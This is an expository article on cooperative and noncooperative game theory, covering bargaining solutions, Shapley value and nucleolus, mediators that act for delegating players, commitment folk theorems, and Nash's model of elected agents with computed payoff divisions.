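# Delegating a Coalition's Joint Decisions to a Coordinating Agent

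## Coalitions, coordinators and fallback payoffs

In game theory, a coalition is a set of agents that choose their actions together. The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs, as long as each has some actions to choose from and prefers some outcomes to others. For example, three haulage firms in one region could form a coalition by pooling their lorries and orders. Working alone, the first firm has regular customers and earns £3,000 a day, while the other two only just cover their costs and earn nothing. Together, the three would earn £12,000 a day because fewer lorries would drive home empty.

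To get the 12, the firms must settle who drives where, whose customers wait on a busy day, and who steps in when a lorry breaks down. A joint policy is a rule that fixes what every member of a coalition does in every situation. The firms could write one themselves, or they could hire a dispatcher and agree to drive wherever the dispatcher sends them. The dispatcher would then be a coordinator, which is a person, program or institution that chooses the coalition's joint policy and that the members obey.

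Hauliers who hire a dispatcher still have to agree on how to divide what they earn. Airiau (2013), in *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, splits forming a coalition into two problems, choosing the members and sharing what they earn. He notes that the two must be solved together, because a rational agent will not join a coalition if it could get more in a different one. The first haulier will stay out if its share of the 12 is less than 3, however good the routes are.

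### What separate choices cost

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of agents who do badly by choosing separately. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

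Player 1 gets one unit more by defecting whatever player 2 does (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for player 2. So both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which the mathematicians Nash and Shapley, in an early paper on poker, define as a set of strategies such that "no player can improve his expectation by changing his own choice" while the others keep to theirs. It is the game's only equilibrium, but both players would prefer (2, 2). Moving there from (1, 1) is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible. Both (2, 2) and (3, 0) are Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality alone is a weak reason to choose an outcome.

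A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player makes the best reply to whatever they do. Here it is 1, because player 2 does the most damage by defecting, and player 1's best reply is to defect too. The minimax payoff equals the equilibrium payoff in this game, but the two can differ. Suppose each player could also defect while giving up 1 of their own payoff to destroy 5 of the other's. Nobody would gain by using this action, so mutual defection would remain the only equilibrium and still give each player 1, but the minimax payoff would drop to −4.

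Promises do not solve the dilemma, because if both players promise to cooperate, each can still earn 3 instead of 2 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. The players lack commitment, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, define as an action that restricts an agent's later choices in a way the agent cannot revise. If both players irrevocably hand their moves to a coordinator, it picks cooperation for both, and each earns 2. But if only player 1 hands over its move and the coordinator cooperates regardless, player 2 defects and earns 3, and player 1 gets nothing. Delegating is therefore safe only if a player knows that the other has also delegated, or if the player's coordinator can make its move depend on whether the other has. A mediator does this by acting only for those who have signed up.

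A model can easily assume this kind of commitment, but it is hard to find in practice. Binmore and colleagues share the doubts of the economist Thomas Schelling, who collected examples of how rarely bargainers can bind themselves to a final offer. An opponent can dismiss a "final" offer as a bluff unless the bargainer would actually want to walk away if it were refused.

### What each party falls back on

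Before agents accept a coordinator, they will compare what it offers with their fallback payoffs, which are what they would get otherwise. A fallback payoff can come from the disagreement point, which is the list of payoffs the parties receive if they never reach an agreement, or from an outside option, which is what one party can get by leaving the talks for good.

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives an example with both a disagreement point and an outside option. Aruna values her house at £50,000, and Mohan would pay up to £70,000 for it. The £20,000 difference is the surplus, which exists only if they trade. If they haggle forever, she keeps the house and he keeps his money, and this outcome is the disagreement point. If another buyer has made Aruna a fixed offer, that offer is her outside option, and taking it ends her talks with Mohan. Disagreement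 payoffs directly affect how the surplus is divided, whereas an outside option often has no effect on the division.

Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement requires everyone's consent, but any single party can cause disagreement by refusing. This makes refusal powerful, so no rational party accepts less than its disagreement payoff.

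The mathematics takes the disagreement point as given, but where it lies depends on the facts of each situation and is often hard to determine. In the prisoner's dilemma, the natural choice is (1, 1), the payoffs the players get if they keep choosing separately. In the version with the destructive action, a player who turns down the deal might get −4 instead, provided the other player has really committed to retaliate.

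### Dividing the gains

The best-known answer to the question of who gets how much is the Nash bargaining solution, from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. Write *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ for the payoffs of the *n* parties under some agreement and *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ for their payoffs at the disagreement point. Among the feasible agreements that give nobody less than *d*, the solution is the one that makes the product of the gains as large as possible:

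(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

Nash derived the rule of maximising a product from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. Kıbrıs states them as four. The parties leave no Pareto improvement unused. If the problem looks the same from every side, they all get the same. Measuring one party's utility in different units does not change which agreement they reach. And if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set of options, they still choose it when other options are removed.

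For two parties, the proof starts by choosing units of utility so that both disagreement payoffs are 0 and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery between it and (1, 1), with most of the weight on (1, 1), and the product would be above 1. The proof then enlarges the set of options to a symmetric region whose edge is the line on which payoffs add up to exactly 2. In that region, the symmetry condition and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). By the last condition, the parties stay at (1, 1) when the added options are removed. Critics dispute this condition because they doubt that the options nobody chooses are irrelevant to a fair bargain. A rival rule by Kalai and Smorodinsky takes into account the most that each party could have hoped for.

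Nash illustrates the rule with two people who barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each puts his own value on every object. In the solution, Bill gives up everything but the box and Jack gives up everything but the hat, which leaves Bill better off by 12 and Jack by 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product only 56. Bill therefore gives Jack the ball, even though Jack values it less, because he has no better way to compensate him.

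If the utility numbers stand for sums of money, Bill can avoid this waste by keeping the ball and paying Jack 5 in cash. Each then gains 9, which raises their total from 17 to 18. Nash notes that bargainers with a common medium of exchange generally end up with equal money profits.

Economists call the assumption behind this transferable utility: parties can pass payoffs between them one for one. It makes the bargaining solution very simple. The gains now have a fixed sum, and a product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each party gets its fallback plus an equal share of the surplus. With a total of *V* to divide,

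*u*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + (*V* − *d*₁ − … − *d*ₙ) / *n*

The three hauliers earn 12 together and have fallbacks of 3, 0 and 0. The surplus is 9, so each firm gets its fallback plus 3, which gives payoffs of 6, 3 and 3. The product of their gains is 27. Giving each firm 4 instead would produce gains of 1, 4 and 4, with a product of 16.

Suppose the first firm finds new customers it can serve alone, so that its fallback rises from 3 to 6, while the coalition still earns 12. The surplus shrinks to 6 and the division becomes 8, 2 and 2. The firm gets 2 more, 1 from each partner, without adding anything to what the coalition earns. This rule therefore gives members a reason to spend effort improving their fallbacks at their partners' expense.

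Equal shares of the surplus depend on Nash's assumption that the bargainers have equal skill. Without this symmetry condition, a family of weighted rules remains, in which each party has a bargaining weight and the weights add up to 1. With transferable utility, each party's weight is its share of the surplus. Weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would give the hauliers 7.5, 2.25 and 2.25.

Attitudes to risk can also shift the outcome, even with equal weights. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. If the Union's payoff is 1 − *t*, the candidate's is *t*, and disagreement gives both 0, they settle on 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of *t*, the product of the two payoffs is largest at a tariff of 1/3, which means the more cautious party concedes more.

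### When some members could go ahead without the rest

Nash's formula covers only the cases where everyone agrees or nobody does. With three parties, two may also do business and leave the third out. The characteristic function records such possibilities by assigning to every coalition *C* a number *v*(*C*), the total that its members can earn by themselves.

In Airiau's basic model, everyone knows the value function *v*, members can pay each other, and a coalition's value depends only on who is in it. The last assumption is often false. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, what a player earns alone depends on what the other player does. A cautious solution is to assign each coalition its minimax payoff, which is what it gets when outsiders act to hurt it most. In the original dilemma, *v* is then 1 for each player alone and 4 for the pair.

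*The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games* (Nash, 2008) studies players who can accept one another as agents. A three-player game in the paper shows how much smaller coalitions matter. The players earn a total of 1 if they all work together, and players 1 and 2 earn a total of 2/3 without player 3. Every other coalition earns 0, including each player alone.

With a disagreement point of zero for every player, the bargaining solution gives each player 1/3. Players 1 and 2 together get 2/3, exactly what they could earn by themselves, and player 3 gets all of the 1/3 that it adds. The pair therefore has no reason either to break away from this division or to welcome player 3.

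The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a coalition's value among its players according to what each one adds. If the players join one after another, each can be given the amount by which the coalition's value rises when that player joins. Using only one order would be unfair, because players who join early have little to add to. The Shapley value therefore averages each player's amount over all possible orders, of which there are six for three players.

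| Joining order | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **4/9** | **4/9** | **1/9** |

Player 3 adds value only when it joins last, and then it adds only 1/3. In the other four orders, player 1 or player 2 joins last and adds the full 1.

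Shapley also showed that, among rules that hand out the whole total, this is the only one with three properties. A player who never adds more than it could earn alone gets that amount. Players who always add the same amount get the same payoff. When two games are combined by adding them together, each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs in the separate games. Airiau finds the last property harder to defend than the others. It makes sense when the games are, say, the bills for two separate services, but in general the combined game may lead to behaviour that has little to do with either part.

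A coalition's complaint is what it could earn alone minus what its members receive. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In this game it gives players 1 and 2 5/12 each and player 3 1/6. Player 3 gets 1/6 more than it could earn alone, and players 1 and 2 together get 1/6 more than the 2/3 they could earn as a pair. Nash's bargaining formula gives the same division if players 1 and 2 bargain with player 3 as a single party, with fallbacks of 2/3 and 0, and then split their share equally.

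So in the same game, player 3 receives 1/3, 1/6 or 1/9, depending on the rule. Airiau concludes that each solution in this literature has its strengths and none is clearly better than all the rest. A coordinator with the power to divide the proceeds has to adopt some rule, and the members have good reason to care which rule it adopts.

### What to ask of a coordinator

Coordinators differ in what they may decide, what makes the commitment to them hold, and what a member gets by refusing to delegate. A dispatcher who only assigns routes leaves the hauliers to argue over how to split the 12, while one who also pays out the takings decides the split too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by taking back its move after the other has delegated, so something has to prevent this, such as a contract that a court will enforce, a program that the other player can read, or the prospect of retaliation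 in later rounds. The first haulier gets 3 by refusing if the other two leave it alone, and less if they can undercut its prices until it loses its regular customers.

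## Mediators that act for whoever signs up

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators in papers of 2006 and 2009. Their mediator offers to play on each player's behalf. It publishes a rule in advance that lists the actions it will take for every set of players who might delegate. Players who refuse play the original game themselves. The mediator cannot fine them, forbid them any action or change the payoffs, so it can influence the game only through the actions it takes for the players who have signed up.

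*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the formal definition. For each possible coalition of delegators, the mediator has a correlated strategy, a single lottery that fixes all the members' actions together. For example, it could toss a coin to decide which of two hauliers goes to the distant customer and which goes to the near one. The general definition also lets players send the mediator messages, but Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a yes or no from each player is enough for a mediator to sustain anything it could sustain with messages. A rule is a mediated equilibrium if no player gains by refusing while all the others delegate.

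### Delegation in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The prisoner's dilemma then has one more row and one more column:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

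If player 2 plays directly, player 1 earns the same by delegating as by defecting, which is 3 if player 2 cooperates and 1 if player 2 defects. If player 2 delegates, player 1 earns 2 by delegating and only 1 by defecting. Cooperating directly is worse than delegating whatever player 2 does. So delegating is never worse than playing directly, and it is better when the other player delegates too.

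Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however. If player 2 is going to defect, player 1 gets 1 with or without the mediator and has no reason to sign. The mediator can break this tie by promising a small payment, say 0.1, to anyone who delegates alone. Delegating then earns strictly more than any other action, whatever the other player does, so both players sign and the mediator never has to pay. The promise works only if the players believe that the mediator can and would pay. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, study mediators that can both play for their clients and promise payments.

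The players must also trust the mediator to follow the rule. Once both have delegated, player 1 would pay the mediator up to 1 to defect secretly for it, which would lower player 2's payoff by 2. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz assume that the mediator is reliable and don't explain in their model why it would stay that way.

### When one player stays out

With more than two players, the rule also has to cover cases where only some sign. In a three-player public goods game, for example, each player holds 1 unit and decides whether to put it into a common pot. The pot grows by half and pays out in equal shares, so each unit put in returns 0.5 to every player.

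| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 |

A player always gains 0.5 by keeping the unit, whatever the others do. Without a mediator, nobody contributes and each ends with 1.

A strict mediator contributes only if all three players delegate. If one of them leaves, it keeps the other two players' units out of the pot. The leaver then ends with 1 instead of 1.5, so nobody has a reason to leave.

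A lenient mediator contributes for whoever has signed. The first player to leave now gets 2. The remaining two get 1 each, and either of them could leave and get 1.5. The last member would then get only 0.5 and would do better by leaving too, so everyone ends up back at 1. If the mediator contributes only when at least two players have signed, the coalition stops shrinking at two members. They get 1 each, the same as without a mediator, and the outsider gets 2.

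The disagreement point is the same under all these rules, since each player gets 1 if nobody contributes. The outside option differs, because a member who leaves the full coalition gets 1 under the strict rule and 2 under the others. Whoever writes the rule for partial membership therefore determines what each member can get by leaving, and so whether the coalition stays together.

The mediator can also follow an intermediate rule and contribute for a remaining pair with probability *p*. The leaver then expects a payoff of 1 + *p*, so all three stay as long as *p* is at most 1/2.

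In this game, the two who stay lose nothing when the mediator stops contributing, because they end with 1 each either way. Ivanov and colleagues analyse a version in which the pot doubles, where stopping leaves them worse off. Including the unit each player starts with, three contributors end with 2 each, while two contributors end with 4/3 each and the outsider with 7/3. The mediator in their version contributes for a remaining pair with probability 3/4. A leaver then expects 2, the same as for staying, and the pair expect 1.25 each, instead of the 1 they would get if the mediator never contributed for them.

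If everyone signs, nobody suffers the punishment that the strict rule threatens. But a single player who refuses, by mistake or out of spite, cancels the arrangement for everyone. Ivanov and colleagues, who train mediators by trial and error, want theirs to be useful to incomplete coalitions too, partly because cooperation then survives an occasional defector.

### Groups that refuse together

In a mediated equilibrium, no player can gain by refusing alone, but players may also refuse as a group. A strong mediated equilibrium is a rule under which no group of any size can refuse together and choose joint actions that leave all of them better off. The strict mediator in the public goods game meets this standard. If two players leave, the third player's unit stays out of the pot, and the two who left get at most 2 in total, compared with 3 as members.

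This kind of stability is rare without a mediator. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma lacks it, because both players would gain by moving to cooperation together. With a mediator, every two-player game has a strong mediated equilibrium. Any Nash equilibrium gives each player at least the minimax payoff, and some Pareto optimal outcome (possibly a lottery) is at least as good for both players as that equilibrium. The mediator plays that outcome if both players delegate. If only one does, it holds the other to the minimax payoff. So neither player can gain by refusing alone, and they cannot both gain by refusing together because the outcome is Pareto optimal.

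For larger groups, the best-known result concerns symmetric games, in which all players have the same actions and swapping two players' actions just swaps their payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every such game has a mediated equilibrium that reaches the highest possible total payoff, *V*. The mediator assigns the roles in the best outcome at random, so each of the *n* players expects *V*/*n*. It also needs a punishment that holds a lone refuser to at most *V*/*n*. Such a punishment always exists. Otherwise, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, the refuser would have a strategy that guarantees more than *V*/*n* whatever the others do. By symmetry every player would have such a strategy, and if they all used it, their total payoff would exceed the maximum, *V*.

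The same argument works for groups of *k* players if *k* divides *n*. If every group of that size could guarantee itself more than its share, the players could split into *n*/*k* such groups and again exceed *V*. So if every number from 1 to *k* divides *n*, there is a rule that withstands all groups of up to *k* players.

When the divisibility condition fails, there may be no strong mediated equilibrium. Suppose three players each name a way to split £100 among themselves. If at least two name the same split, it takes effect, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Whatever split the mediator proposes, the two players who get least have at most £67 between them. They can leave the mediator and name a split that shares the whole £100 between them and makes both better off. The mediator then controls only the third player's vote, so it cannot stop them.

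Peleg and Procaccia's *Mediators and Truthful Voting* describes a similar failure in an election with five voters and four candidates, where the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. Two voters rank *a* first. The other three rank *a* last, and their first choices are *b*, *c* and *d* respectively. If everyone votes truthfully, *a* wins. A mediator can deter any single voter from lying by having the other four vote for the candidate the liar likes least. But if the three who dislike *a* all vote for *b*, the mediator controls only the other two votes and can't stop *b* from winning.

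### Mediators that see the other players' moves

The mediators described so far know only who has delegated. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, study mediators that may know more. For example, a mediator on a network router sees the messages that carry the other players' actions and can choose its clients' actions based on them, but it cannot alter those messages.

This information helps even when the players' interests agree. Suppose two players each choose A or B and get 1 each if they match and 0 otherwise. Both matching outcomes are stable, but a player who has to choose alone does not know which one to aim for. A routing mediator can play A for both players if both delegate, and copy the non-delegating player's action if only one delegates. A player who delegates then gets 1 whatever the other player does.

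For games with finitely many outcomes and no lotteries, Peleg and Procaccia characterise exactly which outcomes each kind of mediator can protect against groups. A simple mediator knows only who has left, so it must fix its punishment without seeing what the leavers do. It can protect an outcome unless some group can answer every possible punishment with a joint action whose result all its members prefer. An informed mediator sees the leavers' actions before it responds, so it can protect an outcome unless some group has a single joint action that makes all its members better off whatever the mediator does. In both cases the protected outcomes form a core, the set of outcomes that no group has both the power and the will to overturn. An informed mediator can protect every outcome that a simple one can, and sometimes more.

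Peleg and Procaccia use the result to construct voting rules under which no group gains by lying if a mediator is ready to punish any group that lies. A theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that without a mediator, unless one voter dictates the outcome, any rule with at least three possible winners sometimes lets a voter gain by lying.

Punishing a refuser can also hurt the mediator's own client. In the game of Chicken, two players each yield or dare:

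| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A mediator can keep both players' payoffs at (0, 0) by daring on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. A player who refuses while the other delegates then gets −1 by yielding or −10 by daring, so both delegate. But if player 2 refuses and dares anyway, player 1 gets −10 instead of the −1 from yielding. Delegating is therefore risky for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

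Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz define a standard that removes this risk. Players have group dominant strategies if, whatever everyone else does, no group can find a joint action that is better for all its members. For delegation to meet this standard, the mediator must always make a best reply on behalf of its clients. For two players and an informed mediator, they prove that an outcome qualifies if and only if no other outcome is better for both players and each gets at least what they could secure by moving first against an opponent who makes a best reply and breaks ties against the first mover.

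In Chicken, a player who moves first can dare and get 1, because the best reply is to yield. A mediator that always serves its clients therefore has to let a refuser have 1, while one willing to harm them can hold the refuser to −1. No outcome in Chicken gives both players at least 1, so none qualifies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the first mover can secure only 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies.

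### How close a mediator gets to the best total

Members want efficiency from a mediator as well as stability. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues measure how much of the possible efficiency a mediator can deliver. Each player in these games has a job to run on one of several machines, and a machine gets slower as its load grows. The social cost is the sum of the delays, weighted by job size.

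Two jobs of size 1 must each use one of two machines. The delay on the fast machine equals its load, and the delay on the slow one is slightly more than twice its load. Each job does better on the fast machine even if the other job is there too, so both use it and each waits 2. Putting them on separate machines would cut the total delay from 4 to just over 3. A third party who can only recommend machines cannot bring this about, because neither job would follow advice to use the slow one. A mediator that acts for both jobs can toss a coin to decide which gets the fast machine, giving each an expected delay of just over 1.5. If one job refuses to use the mediator, the mediator sends the other to the fast machine, and the job that refused waits at least 2.

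Games with jobs of equal size are symmetric, so a mediator can always reach the lowest social cost. With unequal jobs, it may not. In the worst case for two jobs, their sizes are 1 and about 2.41, and the slow machine has about 3.83 times the delay of the fast one for the same load. The social cost is lowest, at 9.66, if the large job has the fast machine to itself and the small job waits 3.83 on the slow one. But the small job will not sign up for that, because it can use the fast machine without the mediator and wait at most 3.41, even if the mediator puts the large job there too. The best mediated equilibrium leaves both jobs on the fast machine at a social cost of 11.66, which is 1.207 times the optimum.

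Moving the small job increases its delay by 0.41 and reduces the large job's by 1. If delays were sums of money, the large job could pay the small job any amount between 0.41 and 1 to move, and both would benefit. But the mediator cannot make either job pay, and without payments the small job's fallback blocks the efficient plan.

Davis and colleagues prove that 1.207 is the worst ratio for two jobs when delay is proportional to load. For any number of jobs, the ratio is at most 2.618, but they know of no example worse than 1.207. If delays can rise with load in any pattern, the worst-case ratio equals the total size of the jobs divided by the size of the smallest. Without a mediator, the best Nash equilibrium has the same worst-case bound. The results with a mediator all assume a well-meaning one that picks the best of the rules the players would accept.

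### Conditional commitments without a mediator

Players can also get the effect of a mediator by each appointing a separate representative. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a divorce with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

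Such arrangements can easily become circular. If two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. A shop's advertisement must then name one definite price for every advertisement the competitor might publish. The newspaper or a legal body would have to check this, so the players still need a third party they both trust.

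The commitments are voluntary, because a player can always choose an action directly. If a player does, the other player's device (any lawyer, advertisement or program that acts for a player) can detect that the player has not committed, but not which action the player has chosen. By the commitment folk theorem, in any two-player game with finitely many actions, payoffs can be equilibrium payoffs with such devices if and only if the players could reach them by a joint lottery over outcomes and each player gets at least the minimax payoff. A single set of devices can support all of these payoffs.

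To support such a payoff pair, each player chooses a device that plays its part in the agreed outcome if the other player has chosen the matching device, and otherwise holds the other player to the minimax payoff. So neither player gains by leaving the agreement. No equilibrium can give a player less than the minimax payoff, because the player could refuse to commit and make the best reply to the other side's expected play. The other side's device cannot prevent this if it cannot see the refuser's action.

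Players can reach some of these payoffs only by randomizing. In one of the paper's examples, two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. To average 5 each, they have to toss a coin to decide who fights, but neither would trust the other to toss it. They can instead use a jointly controlled lottery, in which each player picks heads or tails and the result depends on whether the picks match. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot change the odds.

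A similar folk theorem holds for repeated games, where players retaliate in later rounds against anyone who breaks an agreement. Conditional commitments produce the same set of payoffs in a game played only once. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) later covered players with private information and showed that an equilibrium must then also leave them no reason to misrepresent it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* widened the set of possible payoffs again by letting devices disclose private information only if the other side's device qualifies.

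The folk theorem also permits very unequal bargains. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is 1, so a lottery with payoffs of 2.5 and 1 can be an equilibrium, as can mutual defection. In the version with the destructive action, where the minimax payoff is −4, (3, 0) can also be an equilibrium. Player 2 cooperates for a payoff of 0 because player 1's device would otherwise take the destructive action. If neither player could commit, player 2 would get 1.

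*Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018) treats commitment devices as something to design, and proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency. Efficiency rules out mutual defection in the original prisoner's dilemma, but the payoffs (2.5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2.5) are all efficient. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that a designer who starts from a chosen equilibrium can add actions to the game that deal with rival equilibria and collusion. The designer still has to choose the equilibrium, and the players will disagree about which one it should be.

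## Nash's elected agents: the model and the laboratory experiment

Nash studied a kind of delegation that goes further than signing up with a mediator. Players hand their decisions to a fellow player and set no rule for what that player may do. In his agencies method, a coalition forms when one player accepts another as agent, which Nash compares to granting a power of attorney. The agent makes every decision for the players it represents, and an agent who represents everyone also decides how much each player gets.

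Accepting an agent on these terms looks altruistic. Nash wanted to know whether selfish players might still do it if they played the game repeatedly, since they could then stop accepting an agent who had treated them badly.

### One round of the game

Three players can earn 1 by working together. A pair can earn some smaller amount, and a player alone earns nothing. Each round has up to two elections.

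In the first election, each player either votes to accept one of the others as agent or abstains. If several players vote, a random draw picks one of the votes and the rest have no effect. If all three abstain, the election usually runs again, but with a small probability the round ends and everyone gets nothing.

If player 2's vote for player 1 takes effect, player 2 has no further say in the round. In the second election, players 1 and 3 each decide whether to accept the other. If both accept, a random draw again decides whose acceptance takes effect. If neither does, the election usually runs again. If the round ends before either accepts, players 1 and 2 split equally what their pair can earn, and player 3 gets nothing.

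If player 3 accepts player 1, player 1 becomes the final agent and can divide the total of 1 at will, even keeping all of it. If player 1 accepts player 3 instead, player 3 divides the total, and player 2 has to take whatever player 3 gives, although player 3 had no part in the original deal. Player 1 is free to ignore player 2's interests when casting this vote, and does so in the model.

An acceptance therefore binds a player completely, but only for one round. The model assumes this commitment, since its rules give players no way to withdraw a vote that has taken effect. The agent's only reason to be generous is that the others will vote again in the next round and remember how it divided the last total.

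### When players accept an agent

Players in the model do not choose their votes directly. Each sets a demand, which is the payoff the player thinks an acceptance should bring. Past rounds show how much each agent gives, and this amount is the agent's offer. In the second election, the probability of accepting depends on the difference between the two:

*A* = exp((offer − demand) / *e*)

probability of accepting = *A* / (1 + *A*)

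The number *e* is positive and determines how sharply a player reacts to the difference. For a player who demands 0.40, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Offer | *e* = 0.05 | *e* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 73% | 99.3% |

As *e* gets smaller, the rule approaches a cut-off at the demand. Nash keeps the rule smooth so he can find equilibria with calculus.

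Suppose two players divide 1 under the rules of the second election, and both get nothing if the round ends without an acceptance. Let *e* be 0.05, and let each failed vote end the round with probability 1%. In equilibrium, each player demands about 0.59 but would get only 0.474 from the other, so each accepts in just 9% of votes. The vote usually repeats until one of them accepts. About 95% of rounds produce an agent, who keeps 0.526, and each player averages 0.476 over all rounds.

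An agent who cut the offer from 0.474 to 0.424 would keep more in each successful round, but the other player would accept in only 3% of votes. More rounds would fail, and the agent's average would drop to 0.467. A player who never accepted would be the agent in every successful round, but almost 10% of rounds would end with nothing, and the player's average would still be 0.476.

Being the agent is worth about 0.05 more than accepting one, which is roughly the value of *e*. Each player holds out for this advantage until the risk of ending up with nothing cancels it, so some rounds end without agreement. If the chance that a failed vote ends the round falls from 1% to 0.1%, the players accept less often, each in about 1% of votes, and still agree in 95% of rounds. If *e* also falls to 0.02, the offer rises to 0.49 and they agree in 98% of rounds.

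Nash found the same reluctance in his three-player model. When failed elections were more likely to be repeated, players accepted less often without losing efficiency, like patient negotiators waiting for the other side to concede. He saw another advantage in rare acceptances, which is that two players hardly ever accept at the same moment, so the arbitrary draw between their votes stops mattering.

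The value of *e* can also affect who gets what. In early trials with two players, Nash gave each a different *e* and was surprised to see the division shift. He then used the same value for everyone. He justified this on the grounds that *e* could represent uncertainty about which divisions are feasible, and such uncertainty would affect all players alike.

### Why there are 42 equations

With three players, the first election has six possible votes of acceptance, since each player can vote for either of the other two, and each vote has a probability. Each of the six can lead to a second election with two voters, which adds 12 more probabilities. There are 12 ways to become the final agent, and in each case the agent chooses an amount for each of the other two players, which makes 24 amounts. The 18 probabilities and 24 amounts give 42 numbers that describe how everyone behaves.

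To find an equilibrium, Nash sets the derivative of each player's average payoff to zero with respect to every number that the player controls.

The players control 39 numbers, made up of 24 amounts and 15 demands. There are fewer demands than probabilities because, in the first election, each player sets one demand that governs the votes for both of the others. The probability that player 1 votes for player 2 is *A*₂ / (1 + *A*₂ + *A*₃), where *A*₂ and *A*₃ depend on how player 1's demand compares with the payoff player 1 can expect after accepting player 2 or player 3, respectively. Nash found the probabilities easier to work with than the demands. Using them required three more equations, one to link each player's two probabilities in the first election, which gave him 42 equations for 42 unknowns.

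Symmetry reduces the number of equations needed to 21 if players 1 and 2 are in the same position, and to 7 if all three players are. Alexander Kontorovich, a student who worked on the project, found the first solution with an automatic search in seven dimensions. The team then solved other games by repeatedly changing the payoffs slightly and correcting the previous solution to fit.

Some of the numbers in these solutions are equal for no obvious reason. When players 1 and 2 are in the same position and player 2 casts the vote that makes player 1 the final agent, player 1 gives player 2 the same amount whether player 2 votes alone or as player 3's agent. Nash compares this amount to a market price for the deciding vote.

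He also suggests simplifying the model. Two players who have formed a coalition gain nothing by telling the third which of them is in charge. If they kept this secret, the third player could not treat the two cases differently, and the model would have 30 choices instead of 39.

### What the computed players earn

Nash measures efficiency as the share of the available total that the players receive. In a game where every pair can earn 0.2, efficiency exceeds 90% when *e* is 1/20 or less, even though each failed election has a 1/4 chance of ending in a breakdown. In the earlier game where players 1 and 2 can earn 2/3 without player 3, efficiency approaches 100% as *e* shrinks.

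The table compares the model's division of the total with the nucleolus and the Shapley value when players 1 and 2 are the only pair that can earn anything.

| Players 1 and 2 can earn | Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Elected agents | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.318 |
| | Nucleolus | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| | Shapley value | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.222 |
| 2/3 | Elected agents | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.272 |
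| | Nucleolus | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| | Shapley value | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 |

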